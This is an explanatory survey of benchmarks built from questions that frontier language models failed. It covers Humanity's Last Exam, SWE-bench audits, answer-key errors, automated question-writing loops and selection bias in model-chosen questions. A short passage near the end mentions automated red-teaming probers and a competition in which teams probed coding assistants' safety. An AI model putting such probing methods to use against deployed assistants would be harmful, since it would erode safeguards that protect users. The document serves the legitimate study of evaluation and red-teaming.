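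The same errors limit the scores models can reach on a published set. Once a model solves all the valid items, further progress cannot raise its score, and the plateau may look like a limit of the model. A weaker model can score higher than a stronger one if it happens to make the same mistakes as the answer key. Auditors later looked for such errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that frontier models had failed.

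### Two audits of coding tests

Wrong answer keys can be concentrated among the items that models fail even when a benchmark was not built in rounds. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and its answer key is a set of hidden tests that the model's code must pass. Three experts reviewed each candidate task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task had not mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the task description never gives, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

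About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that failed all of them could score no more than about 84%. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so flawed tests may explain much of the slowdown. The 84% limit is not strict, however, because models that have seen a project's code in training can sometimes supply the details that a task leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes.

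OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. The best model had already passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so if the estimate is right, it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores. The table above counts every faulty item as a failure, so for a benchmark like this one it would overstate the number of faulty items among the failures.

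The remaining failures can also reflect real weaknesses in the models rather than noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised items from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous answers. The leading models of the time still failed some of the cleaned items, including primary-school arithmetic problems. These failures revealed kinds of problem that the models consistently got wrong, a pattern that errors in the original answer keys had hidden.

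## Benchmarks made of questions that frontier models failed, 2024–2026

Since 2024, several teams have searched once for questions that frontier large language models (the most capable of the day) get wrong, and published those questions as a fixed test. These teams usually can't retrain their target after every round, as Wallace and colleagues could, because only a model's developer can retrain or replace it. New models are then tested on the same questions, while auditors look for errors in the answer key.

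### Assembling Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on older tests of academic knowledge. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

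Contributors had to test each question on a set of models before submitting it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all the questions, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. If a question asked for an exact answer, every model had to fail. On a multiple-choice question, one model could answer correctly, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

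People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, and its writer could improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose among the questions that had done well. This produced a private set and 2,700 public questions, later cut to 2,500. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so errors in the answer key could go unnoticed.

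### Low scores at the start

On the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The builders acknowledge that the scores were low "partially by design", because the filter had removed questions that these models could answer.

The number of attempts allows a rough estimate of how much the filter lowered scores. About 81% of attempts did not produce a question that passed. If this was always because a model answered correctly, at least one of at most six models was right each time, so their average score across all attempts was at least 13%. The four models above averaged about 5% on the finished set. Selection does not fully explain the low scores, however, because Grok 2, a model of the same generation that was not used in the filtering, scored only 3.0%.

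The filter models scored above zero partly because of regression to the mean, and guessing could account for much of those scores. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of HLE and have at least five options each. A model that guessed on those and failed everything else would score up to 4.8%, more than any of the models above except o1. HLE's builders warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

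Scores have since risen a long way. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, every reported score was below 30% in mid-2025. In early 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on the questions without images (*HLE-Verified*). By late 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 54.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 46.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

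### Errors in the answer key

HLE's builders invited the public to report errors until March 2025 and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. After two audits of 200 questions each, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. When the builders checked biology, chemistry and health questions, they found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so part of the dispute is about how many experts have to object.

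Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several models attempted it eight times, and an internal team made the final decision. They found 668 items sound, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. The table shows results for five models on questions without images. "Revised items" are those where the researchers changed the question or the official answer.

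| | All items, original | All items, corrected | Revised items, original | Revised items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The researchers revised the question or answer in about 26% of cases, an estimate obtained by dividing the gain on all items by the gain on revised items. Once corrected, the revised items were easier than the rest for every model, and Grok 4.1 scored 14 points higher on them than on the corrected set as a whole. This would be expected if many of them were ordinary questions that got through the filter only because the official answer was wrong.

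One faulty item concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The question was what fraction of the proposals should be accepted if the two models are identical. In theory the answer is exactly 1, but the official answer was "less than 1" because of tiny numerical differences between hardware routines. A model that understood the algorithm and answered 1 was therefore marked wrong.

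The errors in HLE also made models look more overconfident. "Humanity's Last Exam" had reported large gaps between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. On the revised items, the corrections reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of this gap, from 63 to 28.

These gains may be somewhat too large because Zhai and colleagues used models both to find suspicious items and to suggest repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but there were some items, more than a quarter of the benchmark, that they could not resolve.

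Because 26% of the items are faulty, a model that solves all the others and matches the official answer on a fifth of the faulty ones would score only about 79% on the original set.

### New versions of the exam

Scale Labs calls this limit a "noise ceiling" and offers a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to switch to when models reach the ceiling. The September 2026 edition corrects errors and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. These changes push scores in opposite directions, so a model's score could rise or fall between editions even if the model has not changed.

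Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separate the two things that a score combines:

score = sum over difficulty levels of (share of items at that level × accuracy at that level)

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. It scores 55% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 41% if the builders make 70% of the items hard. A model's overall score can therefore fall while the model improves, if the share of hard items rises. In one of the researchers' examples, a small image classifier scored 77% on an ordinary test. After training on a harder mix of photographs, it did better on the hard ones but scored 69% on a test that included more of them.

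If the added items are a random sample of all items at their level of difficulty, one can recover the original score by measuring accuracy at each level and weighting it by that level's share of the original benchmark. Questions written to defeat particular models are not a random sample, because they over-represent those models' weaknesses. For the same reason, nobody can convert o1's 8.0% into a score on an ordinary postgraduate examination.

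The builders also released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The gap between 80.2% and the original leaderboard's top score of 54.8% does not measure progress, because the subset has different contents and probably fewer errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now includes HLE-Diamond in its index of model ability and lists the original exam among its legacy tests.

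### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) selected whole tasks instead of single questions. They started from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks on which leading models had scored above 90%, and replaced each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. After each change, they tested two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model that reasons at length before it answers. They kept revising each task until both models scored below 70%.

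In one task, the model must decide whether a logical expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. Making the expressions longer had little effect, because the researchers' reference model, a reasoning model, evaluated them with a line of Python code. The researchers then replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which a line of code cannot evaluate. They note that if their reference model had not used code, they might have stopped at long expressions, and the task would have been too easy for models that did use it.

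In the first results, the reference reasoning model scored 20.2%. Of two outside models, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 44.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.8%. Kazemi and colleagues warn that the selection may make comparisons with the reference models unfair, but these three scores are not enough to measure how unfair. Regression to the mean should matter less here than in HLE, because nearly every task has 200 questions and the researchers did not remove the questions that the models answered correctly.

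The figures are so low partly because the benchmark reports a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if a model does badly on a few tasks. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 70% on three tasks and had a higher ordinary average than any model not specialised in reasoning, yet two of those models beat it on the harmonic mean. The ordinary average for o3-mini was 54.2%. The benchmark is still used as a test of difficult reasoning, for example in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026).

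### Hard for models but not for people

HLE's questions are hard for nearly everyone. Many earlier adversarial datasets had a different aim, which was to find questions that people can answer and models cannot. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* introduces AdvScore, a measure of how well a dataset still does this. The researchers fitted an item response formula to 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten language models, then calculated for each question:

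AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability)

The margin is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above average for their group. Disagreement measures how much the best human respondents differ in their estimated chance of answering correctly, and it lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. Discriminability raises the score of questions that separate levels of ability. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a negative score means models do better than people.

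| Dataset | Margin | AdvScore in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia) | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (trivia) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step questions) | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The researchers also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding the models released that year. TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 and then fell steeply. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022, the year Bamboogle appeared. The score for AdvQA, the researchers' own dataset, declined least. AdvQA's writers did best with questions that need common sense, particularly about everyday life.

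AdvQA's advantage may come partly from its age and its human respondents. Its questions date from 2023 and TrickMe's from 2019, so models had had less time to train on AdvQA's. Teams of trivia experts supplied many of the human answers to AdvQA, while crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person replied "No idea" and GPT-4 named James Cameron. A negative score can therefore reflect less knowledgeable people as well as better models. The researchers say it is hard to tell why the models improved, and suggest that FM2's decline could come from better fact-checking or from similar questions in the training data.

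All ten models are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test, with 544 prompts that are simple for people and on which a frontier model's failure would be surprising. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a prompt. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved interpreting images. The best models still fail on easy questions, but rarely on the same one every time, so a filter that tests each model once would collect many questions that models failed only by chance.

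### Adversarial NLI after 2020

The datasets from Nie and colleagues' three rounds have not changed since 2019, so they show how difficult such data remains for newer models. The first large language models did poorly on them without special training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the smaller models all scored about 33%, the level of chance. On round 3, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best published result, which implies a score of roughly 40%. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that GPT-3 scored between 34% and 35% on round 2, and that the paper's own, larger model scored at most 39.7%.

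GPT-3 scored about six points higher on round 3 than on round 2, so the order of difficulty did not hold for this model. The difference is around three times what chance would typically produce with sets of this size. GPT-3's training on many kinds of text may have helped with the news, fiction and transcripts added in round 3. Because GPT-3 was not used to select any of the items, its result weakens the already thin evidence that round 3 was harder than round 2 for outside models.

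*Lost in Inference* (2024) found that the dataset was still challenging for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The study also examined items on which people disagree. It compared the distributions of human and model answers on more than 4,500 inference items, each with 100 human labels. Model distributions were closer to human ones in the newer generation of models, and in larger models than in smaller ones.

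*VAULT* (2025) reports that a small RoBERTa model scored about 80% on the pooled rounds after training on machine-written adversarial items. This is hard to reconcile with earlier results. The larger RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues trained on all three rounds had a pooled score of about 55%. The gap is so large that the two projects may have used different test items.

No round-by-round scores are available for the frontier models of 2026, so we don't know whether they have mastered the old rounds or which round is hardest for them. But the claim that the benchmark cannot saturate depended on people adding new rounds, and researchers have mostly kept using the old ones. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) still tests models on round 3, seven years after it was collected.

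### Why scores rise on a fixed set

A higher score on unchanged questions can come from better models, from retest effects or from exposure to the questions in training.

Retest effects matter mainly for the models used to filter the questions. They explain how o1 could score 8.0% on HLE after failing nearly all of the benchmark's questions during filtering, but not how later models reached 40% or 50%. A new model that was no more capable overall could also score slightly higher than the filter models because it had different weaknesses. Grok 2's score of 3.0% suggests that this effect was small.

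Exposure is harder to rule out, because HLE's questions and answers have been public since early 2025. Zhai and colleagues' corrections provide a test, because a model that had memorised the official answers would also repeat the wrong ones. On the revised items, Gemini 3 Pro matched the original key only 19% of the time, and some of those matches will be on items where the question was faulty but the answer was right. If the model had recalled memorised answers at the same rate across the whole benchmark, recall would explain less than half of its 40.4% score. It also answered 49% of the corrected versions correctly, which it could not have done by memorising the old key. Most of the rise up to early 2026 was therefore probably real improvement.

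The same argument is weaker for later models, which could have trained on the corrected answers that Zhai and colleagues published. *Lost in Inference* found almost no effect of exposure for Adversarial NLI and the other inference datasets it examined, but only in models released by 2024.

HLE's private set was meant to show whether a model had already seen the public questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones has probably seen the public ones. But Scale Labs does not publish scores on the private set, and each question that the builders move from it into HLE-Rolling leaves one fewer for this comparison.

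## Automated question-writing loops, 2025–2026

Using human experts to write questions, as Humanity's Last Exam did, is expensive. A language model can write them for far less, so a program can repeat the process for many rounds. In a typical loop, a writer model proposes questions with answers, a check removes the faulty ones, and one or more target models attempt the rest. The program then adds the results to the writer's next prompt. The targets usually stay the same, while the writer gets more information each round about what they get wrong.

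### AutoBencher

An early version of this loop searched for hard topics rather than hard questions. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose five topics at a time, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, and write 50 questions on each. A target model answered them, and GPT-4 received that model's accuracy on every topic before proposing five more. After eight rounds, the program chose the topic that best combined low scores, a wide spread of scores and an unusual ranking of models. A run cost about $15.

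A model that writes questions from memory can only ask about what it already knows. GPT-4 therefore used resources that the target model lacked, taking facts from Wikipedia articles and computing the answers to mathematics questions with Python.

GPT-4 wrote harder history questions when it could see earlier results. The best model got 44% of those questions wrong, compared with 26% when GPT-4 wrote questions without seeing earlier results and 10% on existing history tests written by people.

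Human checkers found wrong answers in about 5% of the questions. Other questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, one question is what happened to the ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, in the Permian–Triassic extinction. The official answer covers only a wave of losses ten million years before the main event, so the correct reply that nearly all of them died out would not match it.

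### ArenaBencher

Instead of choosing topics, Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, rewrote existing benchmarks one question at a time:

1. GPT-4o described the ability that the question tests, such as arithmetic in several steps.
2. It wrote five variants intended to test the same ability, each with an answer.
3. Acting as a judge, it discarded variants that had a wrong answer or tested something else.
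4. The program tried the remaining variants on a random sample of the models and ranked them by how badly those models did. The sample size was the square root of the number of models, rounded up, so three of the six models took part each time.
5. The three hardest variants went into the next prompt as examples. After three rounds, the hardest variant replaced the original question.

The researchers also tried step 4 with one model instead of three. The table covers GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). Separability is the average distance, in percentage points, between the six models' scores and their mean.

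| | Original | Chosen with one model | Chosen with three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best model's error rate | 9.9% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| GSM8K, separability | 15.2 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, best model's error rate | 31.4% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, separability | 8.5 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

Choosing questions with three models produced harder questions, probably because a question that only one model gets wrong may just exploit that model's quirks. But separability fell on both datasets, and also on a set of harmful requests (from 17.1 to 14.5), contrary to the abstract's claim that the updates improve it. On CommonsenseQA, this is partly because three of the six models ended up between 22% and 29%, close to the 20% that guessing scores on five-option questions.

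Liu and colleagues also wanted the updates to be fair, meaning that all the models should fail equally often. They define fairness as 100 minus the average distance between the models' failure rates and their mean. Because a model's failure rate is 100 minus its accuracy, this average distance equals separability. Fairness and separability therefore always add up to 100, so no update can improve both.

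Three experts reviewed 100 of the new GSM8K questions. They judged that 96 were correct and solvable and that 95 tested the original ability. If about 4% of the questions are faulty, answer-key errors account for at most a tenth of the best model's failures, so most of the added difficulty is real. One faulty question had lost the time limit needed to solve it. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the questions, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps.

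All six models in the results were also used to choose the questions, so the experiment cannot show how hard the new questions would be for a model that wasn't used to choose them, or how much this selection lowered the six models' scores.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a similar loop for programming tasks, with a memory of past successes and failures. The loop measures difficulty by running the target models' programs against hidden tests.

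### MetaBench-Harness round by round

In the MetaBench-Harness experiment, Chen and colleagues also let the loop change its own procedure. Between rounds, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 read the records of earlier rounds and proposed changes to its own instructions, checks and scoring programs. It applied the most promising change, then wrote the next set of tasks. The target models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 itself.

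The loop's objective rewards a large gap between the two targets as well as a low average score, and these aims can conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is the gap minus the average. If the stronger model scores s and the weaker one w, then

reward = (s − w) − (s + w)/2 = s/2 − 3w/2

Each point that the weaker model loses adds 1.5 points to the reward, and each point that the stronger model loses subtracts half a point, so the ideal task is one that the stronger model solves and the weaker one fails. Lowering the stronger model's score would raise the reward only if the models' average score had more than twice the weight of the gap between their scores. The agent's instructions, however, create some pressure to lower both scores, because they define a task as too easy if both models pass it.

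On the programming tasks, the two targets scored as follows:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 30.0% | 25.8% | 4.2 |
| Round 2 | 94.8% | 59.1% | 35.7 |
| Rounds 3–4 | 78.5% | 39.6% | 38.9 |
| Round 10 | 83.9% | 29.3% | 54.6 |

Both scores rose sharply after round 1 because the agent fixed a scoring problem. In that round, 121 of 180 attempts failed because of their format, for example because a model had surrounded its answer with explanation. The agent then began to require explicit markers around the answer, without changing the difficulty of the tasks.

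This repair does not explain why Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher in round 2 than the 83.5% it had scored on the original problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that the underlying tasks were too easy and that the formatting failures had hidden this.

Rounds 3 and 4 made the tasks harder for both models. Progress then stalled in rounds 5 to 7, partly because some changes backfired. For instance, asking a model to certify reasoning it had already mastered made the task easier. The agent dropped task types that had not become harder after two attempts and made the remaining ones harder in rounds 8 and 9. From round 4 to round 10, the changes mostly widened the gap between the two models, which grew by almost 16 points, while their average score fell by only about 2 points, from 59% to 57%. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by 5 points.

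In one task, the model was originally given a list of numbers and had to produce a second list that satisfied an equation. By round 5, it had to find a mistake in a program that checks such answers and construct a wrong answer that the program would accept. By round 9, the mistake appeared only if the list had more than 1,000 numbers, an odd length and a repeated value.

Three outside models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, give better evidence about difficulty:

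| | Original | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 93.5% | 94.8% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 78.8% | 94.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 79.9% | 72.8% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, no reasoning | 69.4% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 73.6% | 84.5% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 45.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |

All six scores fell by 10 to 45 points between rounds 2 and 10, so the tasks became harder for models that had no part in the loop. However, Kimi K2.5 without reasoning did slightly better on the final set than on the original problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning did about equally well on both.

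Some of the added difficulty may have little to do with programming. In 91% of the final tasks, the agent had tightened the rules on answer format, and formatting had made round 1 misleading. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, judged that 70% of the final tasks were sensible rewrites, tested the intended ability and had a reliable scoring program, compared with an average of 44% across all rounds. A falling score in a middle round could therefore partly reflect faulty tasks. If the judge was right, though, flaws do not always lower scores, because Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 16% of the final tasks and so must have passed nearly half of the flawed ones.

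A second run started with 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and lasted five rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.0%, 73.3%, 86.7%, 76.7% and 63.3%, while GPT-5.4 never exceeded 13.3%. With so few problems, each is worth at least three percentage points, so chance could explain much of the change between rounds. The outside models' scores changed more clearly; DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning fell from 90.0% on the original problems to 33.3% in round 5.

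The agent again needed feedback to write difficult problems. When it wrote mathematics problems without testing them on any model, they were easier than the originals, and three of five outside models solved all of them.

### Whether the failures persist

A model can fail a question by chance, and collecting such failures provides little information. In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether one failure predicts others. Ten models took turns questioning one another over 3,600 rounds. The questioner saw how its opponent had answered earlier questions, then wrote a new one with an answer and a way to check it. Before the opponent saw the question, three judge models from outside the contest all had to agree that it was sound.

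The judges rejected about 16% of the questions, and about 10% exposed a failure. Models that answered well did not always write good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its opponents' questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. Some rejected questions in the tournament had official answers that contradicted the questioner's own calculations. Sometimes a questioner identified a flaw while checking its work but left the question unchanged.

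To test whether the failures persisted, the researchers split the four games between each questioner and answerer in half. They used the first half to find exposed areas, meaning subjects such as logic or natural science in which the answerer had failed at least once. In the second half, answerers failed 31.4% of the same questioner's new questions in exposed areas and 7.1% in control areas. When a different model wrote the new questions, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. The failures therefore did not depend only on particular questions or one questioner's style.

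These results may still reflect general ability more than specific weak areas. The models' overall failure rates ranged from 1.4% for GPT-5.5 to 35.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so weak models account for a disproportionate share of the exposed areas. Suppose each model failed at its overall rate in every subject, and so had no specific weak areas, and faced three questions per subject in the first half. The expected failure rates on new questions would still be about 22% in exposed areas and 8% elsewhere. General ability could therefore account for more than half of the observed gap. The rest suggests that some weaknesses are specific, though differences between the questioners could also contribute.

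### A search that narrows

After exposing a failure, LivingArena's questioners stayed in the same subject for the next question 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. Returning to a weak area is a good way to confirm it, but a questioner that does little else will stop finding new kinds of failure. LivingArena therefore gives less credit for the third and later failures exposed in a subject. In a separate comparison of instructions, questioners repeated a subject after 24.7% of failures under the full instructions and after 35.6% under simpler ones that didn't tell them to attack weaknesses or keep raising the difficulty.

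Narrowing makes a drop in finds harder to interpret. In the discovery model used for the twenty-round experiment, probers had a 10% chance per round of finding each of the harder failure types. If a prober spends nine-tenths of its attempts on variations of one old trick, its chance of finding each of the others falls to about 1%. With 30 of these types left, the expected finds drop from three per round to 0.3. The builders might conclude that the target had improved, even though the drop came from the prober making fewer attempts to find other failures.

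Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, measured repetition in R-Zero, a training method in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. R-Zero penalises similar questions within a batch but keeps no record of earlier batches. Over the rounds, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even though the penalty fell, which suggested growing variety. Comparing the wording of questions will miss repetition when different scenarios require the same calculation, as can happen with a question about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels.

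The researchers' own method stores past questions and compares the programs that would solve them. With it, the share of questions that were repeats fell from 59% to 53%.

They also scored solvers from different rounds on 200 questions from each round. Their method rewards questions on which about half of the current solver's answers agree, so that solver's score should stay near 50%.

| Questions from | Solver trained for one round | That round's target |
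|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Round 2 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Round 3 | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Round 4 | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| Round 5 | 41.0% | 47.0% |

The unchanged solver's score fell 14 points, while the targets' scores stayed within a few points of one another, so someone who followed only the newest target would see almost no increase in difficulty. However, GPT-4o supplied the official answers, and if it made more mistakes on the later questions, those errors would account for part of the drop.

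Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, also found that an automated prober rewarded only for success became less varied over time, and sooner against a static target.

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a competition run by Amazon. Five university teams built programs that probed the safety of coding assistants, and five other teams defended the assistants. Four tournaments produced 19,683 conversations. The average distance in meaning between conversations was 0.302 within a tournament and 0.327 between tournaments, so each tournament added somewhat different material. The organisers scored the probing teams partly on variety, and several independent teams are less likely than one program to rely on a single trick.

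These averages show that the material changed between tournaments, but the search could still have narrowed within each one. Goyal and colleagues report that the probing teams later concentrated on the easiest kind of failure to produce. Teams that had done well tended to fall in the rankings, which the organisers attribute partly to defenders learning to block the methods those teams had revealed.

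### Checking questions that people cannot solve

Most of these loops rely on models to check the questions. People reviewed a sample of arithmetic problems for ArenaBencher, but human review becomes impractical when the questions are too hard for the reviewers. Agreement among models is a weak substitute, because models can make the same mistake. Chen, Tu and colleagues acknowledge that no experts systematically audited LivingArena's judges.

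*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) proposes grading answers without a trusted answer key. An answer counts as correct unless another model can point to a specific error that a judge can verify. A person may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is right but can often tell whether a counterexample refutes one of its steps.

A model writes a question and answers it, and every other model looks for errors in the answer or ambiguities in the question. A single confirmed objection removes the question. The other models then answer each remaining question, and the model that wrote the question must accept each answer or identify a fault in it. An answer also fails if it leaves out steps that a judge would need to check it.

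When the two models disagree about a fault, they can debate it for up to five turns each, and the other models then vote. If the vote is not unanimous, people decide, but only on the disputed point.

The researchers tested this with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352, and the human rulings took about 90 hours of work. The difficulty of a question comes from the results, through a formula much like the Rasch model:

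P(answer stands) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(answerer's strength − author's strength − question's extra difficulty)))

A model is a strong author if its questions pass the filter and other models still fail them. A question's extra difficulty is how much harder it is than the author's other questions.

The resulting ranking of answerers correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. This is moderate support, since a group that includes both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 is easy to put in roughly the right order. The more useful result is that the ranking hardly changed when weak models, even GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators. This suggests that people could also judge disputes between models that are better at mathematics than they are. But the human adjudicators were allowed to consult language models, which may have increased the agreement.

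An answer with no confirmed error may still be wrong. As a partial check, GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of such answers to the same questions and found contradictions in 4.2% of them, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. The low share for frontier models is reassuring, but this check misses mistakes that both models make.

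The filter also limits how hard the questions can become, because it keeps a question only if the model that wrote it can answer it convincingly. AutoBencher avoided this limit by giving the question-writing model outside information, which works only where such information exists. Marro and colleagues add that their method is better suited to fields such as mathematics and programming, where a critic can point to a specific error, than to subjective ones such as creative writing.

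Because correctness depends on the critics, builders can run stronger critics on old questions without writing new ones. If these critics find errors that earlier ones missed, an old model's score can fall even though its answers haven't changed.

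## Which models lose most when models choose the questions, 2026

When models choose which questions a benchmark keeps, the remaining questions may be harder for every model or mainly for the models that chose them. Phang and colleagues saw signs of both in 2021, when scores fell for nearly every model but relatives of the filtering model also dropped in the rankings. Several studies from 2026 measured the extra loss for the models that chose the questions. It is several points when a model is scored on the same answers used in the selection, and about one point when it is scored on new answers. The extra loss is usually smaller still for related models that were not used in the selection. A model much stronger than those that chose the questions may lose almost nothing.

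### What a model's own vote does to its score

In a hypothetical example, builders test models A, B, C and D on a pool of questions and keep those that fewer than half of the models, meaning at most one, answer correctly. The table shows when A's answer affects whether a question is kept.

| Correct answers among B, C and D | If A fails | If A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | kept | kept |
| 1 | kept | removed |
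| 2 | removed | removed |
| 3 | removed | removed |

A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three models is right. The builders then keep the question if A gets it wrong and remove it if A gets it right. A's vote therefore adds some questions that A gets wrong to the benchmark and removes some that it gets right.

The cost to A becomes visible if an outside model, U, takes its seat. Nothing changes on questions where A and U do equally well. Say that the original panel kept 200 questions, of which A answers 20. With U in A's seat, 20 questions that A fails drop out, because U answers them, and 30 questions that A answers come in, because U fails them. A now answers 50 of 210 questions, or 24%, instead of 20 of 200, or 10%. In general, if A answers s of the n questions its panel keeps, and the swap removes e of A's failures and adds l of its successes, then

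A's score with A on the panel = s / n

A's score with U in its seat = (s + l) / (n − e + l)

Removing failures and adding successes cannot lower a percentage, so the second score is never below the first. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* proves this for any panel, threshold and pool of questions.

The proof requires scoring the same answers that were used as votes. If A takes the test again, it may pass some questions it failed before and fail some it passed. Its vote will probably still have lowered its score, but this is no longer certain.

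### How large the penalty is

To measure the penalty, the researcher used stored results from two benchmarks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, and MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. For each panel size, the researcher drew 100 random panels, replaced a member with an outside model and rescored that member. Any replacement slightly changes the set of questions, so the researcher subtracted the change in that member's score when the same outside model replaced a different panel member.

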